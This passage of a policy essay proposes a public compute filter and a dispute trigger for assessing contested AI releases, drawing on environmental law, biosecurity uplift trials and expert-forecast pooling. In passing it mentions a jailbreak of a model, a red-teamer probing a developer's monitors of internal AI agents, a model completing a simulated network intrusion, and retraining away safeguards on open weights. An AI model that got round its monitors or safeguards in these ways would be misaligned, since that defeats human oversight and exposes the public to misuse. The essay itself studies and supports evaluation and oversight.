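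They were then asked what result from a future trial would worry them. They thought a fivefold improvement among novices would correspond to a doubling of the chance of an epidemic. The smaller increase in risk makes sense, because an attacker needs materials, patience and a motive as well as laboratory skill, and some of the existing risk comes from people who are already skilled.

### Precautionary classification

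Developers had to decide how to treat their models before these results existed. On July 17, 2025, three weeks into the trial, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and classified it as "High" for biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies as High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

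OpenAI's definition measures uplift against the tools available in 2021. If each new model were instead compared with the best one already on sale, a series of small improvements could add up to a large danger without any single release showing much uplift. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other current models during the jailbreak dispute had this limitation, although it was a fair way to judge whether withdrawing one model would achieve anything.

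Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* explains that those safeguards corresponded to a capability threshold called CBRN-3. In 2026 Anthropic divided the chemical and biological threat into two categories. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with a basic technical education. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage, and help for attackers who already have expertise.

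In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. These statements are compatible because speeding up a competent team is different from enabling it to build something new. But distinguishing the two requires judgment, and in this case Anthropic made that judgment. Hong's trial has almost no bearing on CB-2, because beginners' struggles to grow cells reveal little about what a trained virologist could do with the same model.

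### Acting before proof

Trial results for a model tend to arrive after people have stopped using it. Hong's trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out the following February. Less than four months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5. A more conclusive trial would need to be much bigger. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, a standard calculation calls for about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is four times as many people as Hong and colleagues had, and they would all need to work in a laboratory for eight weeks.

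The possible harm is also large enough to matter at low probabilities. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a model that enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and does well in a study of how attackers would operate. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, the expected damage would be $1.2 billion a year, which would justify spending a lot on testing.

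The mid-2025 models probably fell short of that level. The pooled analysis of Hong's trial suggests an improvement of about 2 percentage points on the three central tasks, with an upper limit of about 9, and those tasks were easier than making influenza. But a regulator who waits for a trial to show a 10-point improvement will be acting after the dangerous model is in use.

Opponents of early action can point out that this arithmetic would justify it for almost any imagined catastrophe with a high enough death toll. *Pfizer* answers part of the objection by requiring some evidence of a mechanism. Some exists here, since novices with AI did get further through the procedures. The evidence for the rest of the causal chain is much weaker. RAND's planners did no better with a model, the trial left out the acquisition of materials, and the specialists whose estimates are used in the calculations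 predicted the trial's results less accurately than generalists did.

Precaution also harms legitimate users, in ways that are hard to count. A filter that blocks questions about viruses will sometimes block a student or a vaccine researcher. If an equally capable model is free to download, one company's filter mostly inconveniences honest users, since a determined attacker will use the other model. This is the most serious objection for a company acting alone, and it is a reason to apply the same trigger to every developer.

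On balance, the evidence supports early assessment and safeguards for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can relax a filter within hours if a better trial finds no effect. The case for early assessment of open models is even stronger, because nobody can recall them. The case for an outright ban on the same evidence is weaker. The 2026 pathogen policy imposes such a ban on experiments that carry a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result, and the researchers who lose their funding may never be able to show what they would have found.

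Anyone who classifies a model on a precautionary basis should also say what would change the classification. OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions in 2025 were reasonable given what the companies knew. But a precaution can last indefinitely if there is no stated test for lifting it, and critics have no specific experiment they could run to challenge it.

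## How a trigger for disputed AI releases could be built

The triggers in environmental law, pathogen research and AI regulation differ in which fact activates them, what evidence the law requires, who decides and what happens next.

| Trigger | Relevant fact | Evidence standard | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish roads below the size threshold | Effects on the environment | Significant effects are likely | National planning board | Full assessment, then approval or refusal |
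| NEPA's old controversy factor | A dispute over a project's effects | Evidence casts serious doubt on the agency's conclusion | The agency, then a court | Full statement; the agency may still approve |
| CEQA | Effects on the environment | Substantial evidence supports a fair argument | The agency, then a court | Full report; the agency may still approve |
| EU Habitats Directive | Effects on a protected site | Objective information cannot exclude a significant effect | National authority | Assessment; refusal if reasonable doubt remains, with a narrow exception |
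| US pathogen policy of 2026 | Possible results of an experiment | The experiment "could potentially result" in a listed outcome | The scientist, then an independent body | Review; no federal money for the most dangerous group |
| EU AI Act, compute presumption | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | The Commission | The provider assesses the risks; no approval |
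| EU qualified alert | Risk or capability of one model | Reason to suspect | Majority of the scientific panel | The Commission may investigate |
| SB 53, for large developers | Training compute and revenue | Fixed figures | The developer applies the figures | Published summary of the developer's own assessment |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Whether a model is "covered" | Left to officials | Federal officials | NSA review; release allowed if the deadline passes |
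| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | Classified benchmark | Federal officials | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |

Evidence from outside experts plays no role in several of the AI triggers. It does play a role in the EU's alert, but the Commission may decline to act on it. Under California's rule, such evidence can compel a full report, but this also leads to more lawsuits and delay.

A law could combine a numerical filter, which would catch most models, with a dispute trigger for models that the filter misses or misjudges. The two-stage design below is an original combination of parts from these cases. No law or bill contains it in this form, and its figures and deadlines are illustrative.

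### A public filter

A developer would need an assessment before releasing a general-purpose model if any one of three published thresholds applied:

- the model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP;
- the developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research;
- the model scores above a set level on a public test of cyber or biological ability.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using several thresholds, any one of which would trigger an assessment, because a system trained on unusual data can be dangerous in one field and still do poorly on general tests. Leaked answers can inflate scores on a public test, but when the test is used only to decide which systems to assess, an inflated score just leads to an unnecessary assessment.

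The thresholds would be public even if some of the later tests were secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) proposes such a public screen alongside classified tests, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether it faces a review. She regards compute as a screen, not a definition of risk.

A compute filter alone would miss some models that are easy to misuse. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models had crossed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's latest models had not, although American government tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to jailbreaks than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A lower threshold would catch more such models but give assessors more work, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people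 at specialised non-profits and government institutes assess frontier AI full-time.

The regulator could exempt a harmless model within ten working days. Some exemptions would be mistaken, and some developers would change their models after assessment, so the dispute trigger would apply to exempted and altered models as well as to those below the filter.

### Four questions

Outsiders can't object to a release they don't know about. Any developer of a general-purpose model above 10^24 FLOP would publish a short notice 30 days before release. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million, so the duty would spare most student projects. For the next 20 days, anyone could send evidence to three technically trained examiners at the regulator, who would ask:

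1. Is the claim specific about an effect?
2. Does it rest on evidence or relevant expertise that others can check?
3. Would it change the release decision if true?
4. Has it gone unanswered on the merits?

If all four answers are yes, the developer would have to have the disputed effect assessed before release. The assessment would cover only that effect, much as California now limits the review of housing that narrowly misses an exemption. The assessment would not by itself give anyone the power to refuse release.

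A specific claim names something the model can do and describes how harm could follow. "The model is unsafe" is too vague, but "the model can write working attacks on a common make of router" is specific enough. A claim could also identify a gap in the developer's testing, if the submitter explained how filling it might reverse the result. This is more lenient than California's rule, under which Hagemann's suggestion of further study was not enough in Berkeley. The leniency makes sense for AI because outsiders usually can't run the missing tests themselves.

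To make evidence checkable, a submitter could supply test logs, prompts and settings, or an expert could reason from stated facts. Some of this material would be too dangerous to publish, but an independent evaluator could check it privately and report whether it supports the claim. METR has done something similar. According to Brundage and colleagues, it read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

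Examiners can judge whether a claim would change the release decision only if the developer has said what would change it. Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how companies could apply these criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Each notice would therefore state which test result would make the developer delay the release or add safeguards. The examiners could apply a standard criterion if the developer's own was too lenient.

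The last question adapts the rule from *Standing Rock* that an agency must resolve a serious criticism, not just respond to it. The developer would have ten days to reply. The critic could respond once, and after that would need new evidence to reopen the matter. The examiners would then decide whether the reply had corrected the fault or shown that the conclusion survives it, and publish their reasons. They wouldn't need the critic to be satisfied. This settles who judges the reply and when the dispute ends, which the American courts left unclear.

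### Three submissions

Suppose a developer plans to release a programming model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is below the filter. The developer had it try 20 times to break into a simulated company network, and it failed every time. In its notice, the developer says it would delay release if the model could complete the attack. The examiners receive three submissions.

One submission is a petition in which 40,000 signatories call the company reckless and ask the government to keep the model off the market. They name no effect, so the examiners do not consider the petition further. If a signatory had attached a test log, the examiners would treat the log as a separate submission.

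A rival company might complain that the model finds software flaws better than the rival's own restricted product does. It might give a score from an internal test but refuse to share the tasks. The claim would be specific, but nobody could check it, so the examiners would send it back and invite the rival to give the tasks to an independent evaluator. If the evaluator got the same score, the rival's commercial interest would no longer matter much. The examiners would still ask whether older models that anyone can use do equally well. A complaint based on Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably have failed at this point, if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right.

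The third submission comes from an evaluator who had early access. She found that the developer had stopped each attempt after an hour and hadn't let the model run code. When she gave it ten hours and let it run code, it completed the attack in 4 of 20 attempts. She attaches the logs. By the developer's own criterion, this result would delay the release.

The developer replies that the difference between 0 and 4 successes could be luck. That is possible, since a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would fail 20 times in a row about 12 percent of the time. But a model with that success rate can still complete the attack, so the reply doesn't answer the criticism and the examiners order an assessment. The developer would have had a better answer if it had repeated the evaluator's test with the release safeguards on and they had blocked every attempt.

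### Combining forecasts

Even if a developer gives a good answer, qualified experts may still disagree about how likely the harm is. The examiners could then ask a panel of experts for probability estimates, and order an assessment only if it seemed worth the cost.

Suppose the harm would cost $10 billion. Four experts put its probability at 0.01 percent and two put it at 1 percent. An assessment would cost $5 million, including the cost of delay, and would avert half the expected loss. All these figures are invented. The calculation is:

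expected benefit = probability × harm × share of the loss averted

The assessment breaks even at a probability of 0.1 percent, because 0.001 × $10 billion × 0.5 = $5 million. Some of the six experts' forecasts are far above that figure and the rest are far below it, so the result depends on how the examiners combine them.

| Rule | Combined probability | Expected benefit | Assess? |
|---|---|---|---|
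| Mean | 0.34% | $17 million | Yes |
| Logarithmic pool | About 0.047% | About $2.3 million | No |
| Median | 0.01% | $0.5 million | No |

The mean is the sum of the six probabilities divided by six. The logarithmic pool, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, converts each probability into odds and takes their geometric mean, which for six numbers is the sixth root of their product. The median is the middle forecast, or halfway between the middle two when the number of experts is even.

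A statute that requires an assessment whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost therefore sets a threshold only if it also specifies how to combine the experts' opinions. If opinions are combined by taking the mean, one expert on a panel of up to ten can compel an assessment by saying 1 percent, even if everyone else says 0.01 percent. With the median, at least half the panel must say 1 percent. In practice, the mean works much like California's rule, under which a credible minority is enough, and the median is close to the majority vote of the EU's scientific panel.

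The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean with an example in which one expert says 1 percent and another says 10 percent. The logarithmic pool is about 3.2 percent, and the mean is 5.5 percent. The essay argues that the mean is the better answer for someone who has no idea which expert to trust. The same reasoning applies to the panel of six. If there is a one in three chance that the two worried experts are right and a two in three chance that the other four are, the probability of harm is 0.34 percent.

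But the mean is easy to manipulate upward. If one of the worried experts said 60 percent instead of 1 percent, the mean would rise to about 10 percent, while the median wouldn't change. The logarithmic pool is easy to manipulate downward. If one of the four unworried experts said one in a trillion, the pool would fall from 0.047 percent to about 0.002 percent, while the mean would barely move.

The mean also depends on who is on the panel. In *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM*, Ha-Duong (2008) studied expert opinions on climate change in which a minority dissented. He notes that averaging gives more weight to the view that more experts hold, and that experts' opinions are not independent. If the examiners added twenty experts who shared the majority's data and view, the mean would fall to 0.086 percent, which is too low to justify the assessment, even though they would have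 brought no new evidence.

Other regulators have had to choose between the mean and the median. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its safety goals in terms of the mean of the probability distribution (NRC 1999). For earthquakes, a comment published by the US Department of Energy (DOE 1992) supported a draft position that allowed median hazard curves because they are more stable than mean ones. The draft included a correction factor to make up for using the median.

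The mean seems the better rule for irreversible harms, provided that a neutral body appoints the panel before any dispute arises and each expert explains how the harm would happen. A very high or very low forecast with no explanation would not count. The examiners should also let the experts see one another's evidence before they give final figures, because the biosecurity forecasters' answers moved much closer together when they shared evidence.

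The other inputs are just as uncertain. If the assessment averted only a tenth of the loss, its benefit, calculated using the mean, would be $3.4 million, less than its cost. That could easily happen if the developer were free to ignore the findings.

### Testing an unreleased model

Without special access, outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so they can submit evidence only about earlier versions or about faults in the developer's published method. Critics of a planned bridge, by comparison, can gather evidence at the site themselves, for example by counting swans from the riverbank.

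One response is to put independent evaluators inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Nuclear regulators and bank examiners already inspect companies on site. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

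METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators whatever they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers tell the evaluators that reason. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and to control the text, apart from narrow redactions.

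Under a dispute trigger, these evaluators could file submissions, and their contracts would have to protect their right to do so. A firm below the filter probably couldn't host a permanent team. If a claim was specific and important, and lacked evidence only because nobody outside the firm could test the model, the examiners could order the firm to give a registered evaluator five days' access.

Five days is enough to repeat a test but often not enough to find an unexpected danger. The examiners also can't order access until somebody suspects a problem, and small firms attract less attention. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for future access have a reason to soften their findings. A statute can only partly remove that pressure.

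### Manufactured doubt

The tobacco industry spent decades paying for research that made the harm from smoking look uncertain, because governments were slow to act while scientists seemed to disagree. A dispute trigger weakens this tactic, since doubt about safety leads to more scrutiny. But it also gives opponents of a release a reason to exaggerate the danger. A developer could still pay experts to make it look as if a sound criticism had been answered.

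Anyone who submits or responds to evidence should disclose who paid for the work and whether they stand to gain. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators couldn't then be paid more for a favorable result, but those who want another contract would still have a reason to please the client.

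Disclosure shows examiners where to look for bias but not whether the evidence is sound. *Structured expert judgment* (2015) points out that all experts have jobs and reputations to protect, and that they would disagree even if none of them had any interests. Examiners who dismissed everyone with a stake would have few competent witnesses.

Requiring opponents of a release to also report the tests that found nothing alarming would be more effective. An opponent who runs 50 tests on a harmless model will probably get at least one false alarm, and that result is much weaker evidence when the other 49 are reported with it. Developers should follow the same rule when they reply. It is still hard to prove that a list of tests is complete, particularly if the tests were run on private computers.

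### Complaints from rivals

A competitor has a lot to gain from delaying a rival's release by a few weeks, but it may also be one of the few organisations with the skill to find a real flaw. Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, develops its own AI models. Barring competitors from the process would therefore exclude valuable evidence.

An independent evaluator would have to reproduce a competitor's result before that result could delay a release. The 20-day window would prevent competitors from raising last-minute challenges. Evidence submitted after the window closed would go to the officials who monitor models after release, unless it showed a danger of mass casualties. The regulator could fine a company for knowingly submitting false results.

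These rules would not stop a competitor from sending a series of true but trivial findings, each of which would take the developer time to answer. Large fines might also frighten honest researchers, who can't always be certain of their results. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research, but someone would have to judge whether the research was done in good faith.

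### Time limits and defaults

Delay harms people who would have used the model, including security teams that want to repair their software before an attacker finds the flaws. A long delay can cost more than the assessment is worth. In the invented example, suppose the assessment itself costs $2 million of the $5 million, and the rest is the cost of a 30-day delay at $100,000 a day. If the expected benefit is $17 million, the assessment is worthwhile with a delay of up to 150 days. If the harm it is meant to prevent were half as likely, the expected benefit would be $8.5 million and the limit would be 65 days.

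A deadline needs a default outcome for the day it expires. De Mooy wants reviews to have a maximum length and end in permission to release, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its grounds. She also proposes a closed list of outcomes:

- release;
- release with conditions;
- limited release;
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence;
- restriction under a named law.

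The government would have to explain each decision in writing, and the developer could appeal to another authority.

An assessment under the dispute trigger could last 30 days, with one extension of 30 days if the assessors explained why they needed it. After that, the developer could release a model that runs only on its own computers, since it could still withdraw the model later. The time limit would pause whenever the developer owed the assessors information, so that it couldn't use up the assessment period by answering slowly.

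Some questions take longer to answer than any reasonable deadline allows. Hong's laboratory trial of biological uplift lasted eight weeks, which would use up almost all of the 60 days before anyone had analysed the results. Assessors facing such a question would have to rely on quicker and weaker evidence, such as written tests, and recommend safeguards that the developer could relax later.

### Models that anyone can download

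The same default would be dangerous for an open model, which its developer can't withdraw. If the assessment took more than 60 days, the developer could offer the model through its own servers but couldn't release the weights until the assessment was finished. A judge would have to approve any delay beyond 120 days.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to estimate the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if governments required closed weights, companies protected their models against jailbreaks, and synthetic DNA makers screened their customers and orders. The forecast combined these measures, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from closed weights.

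Assessors of an open model also have to consider how others could modify it, because anyone with the weights can train away the safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, outside reviewers criticised drafts of the risk assessment, which covered attempts to make the model more dangerous through further training. Under a dispute trigger, a critic could similarly cite what a cheaply retrained version could do.

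A national law would do little about weights that a foreign developer publishes abroad. If an equally capable foreign model were already available, holding back a domestic one would achieve little, and the examiners would have to count that against the claim. Open models also let independent researchers study AI without a company's permission. Calculations of costs and benefits tend to omit this benefit because nobody knows how to quantify it.

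### The case for having no dispute trigger

A legislature could leave out the dispute trigger and still learn a lot about AI risks. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. They defend California's approach, which requires companies to disclose their practices and lets government bodies verify their claims. The resulting evidence can inform later laws. Under a dispute trigger, officials would have to judge technical arguments before researchers have agreed on how to measure most of the risks.

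A simpler system would also need fewer specialists. The examiners, evaluators and forecasting panel would require some of the same scarce people who could otherwise assess the most capable models. If the filter misses too many dangerous models, the regulator can lower its threshold without deciding whose evidence is better. A lower threshold also catches dangerous models that no outsider has thought to test, whereas a dispute trigger depends on someone noticing the danger.

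Regular outside scrutiny could make the trigger unnecessary for the largest developers. An evaluator who is already inside a company can investigate a disputed result without waiting for three examiners to rule on it. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of American frontier AI rules. In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. The government has not yet decided which companies and models the law will cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

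These arguments are convincing for developers that already face continuous assessment. They are weaker for a small firm about to publish the weights of a capable model, because no auditor visits it and monitoring afterwards can't undo the release. Lowering the threshold to cover every such firm would mean assessing many harmless models, and a new technique could still produce a dangerous model below the new threshold.

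A legislature unsure about the dispute trigger could start with a two-year trial covering only open models below the filter. The examiners would publish their answers to the four questions but could not delay a release. The trial would show how many submissions were specific and checkable, how often rivals filed them, and whether seriously disputed models later caused harm. If almost no submissions met the test, the legislature could drop the trigger and spend the money on assessors.
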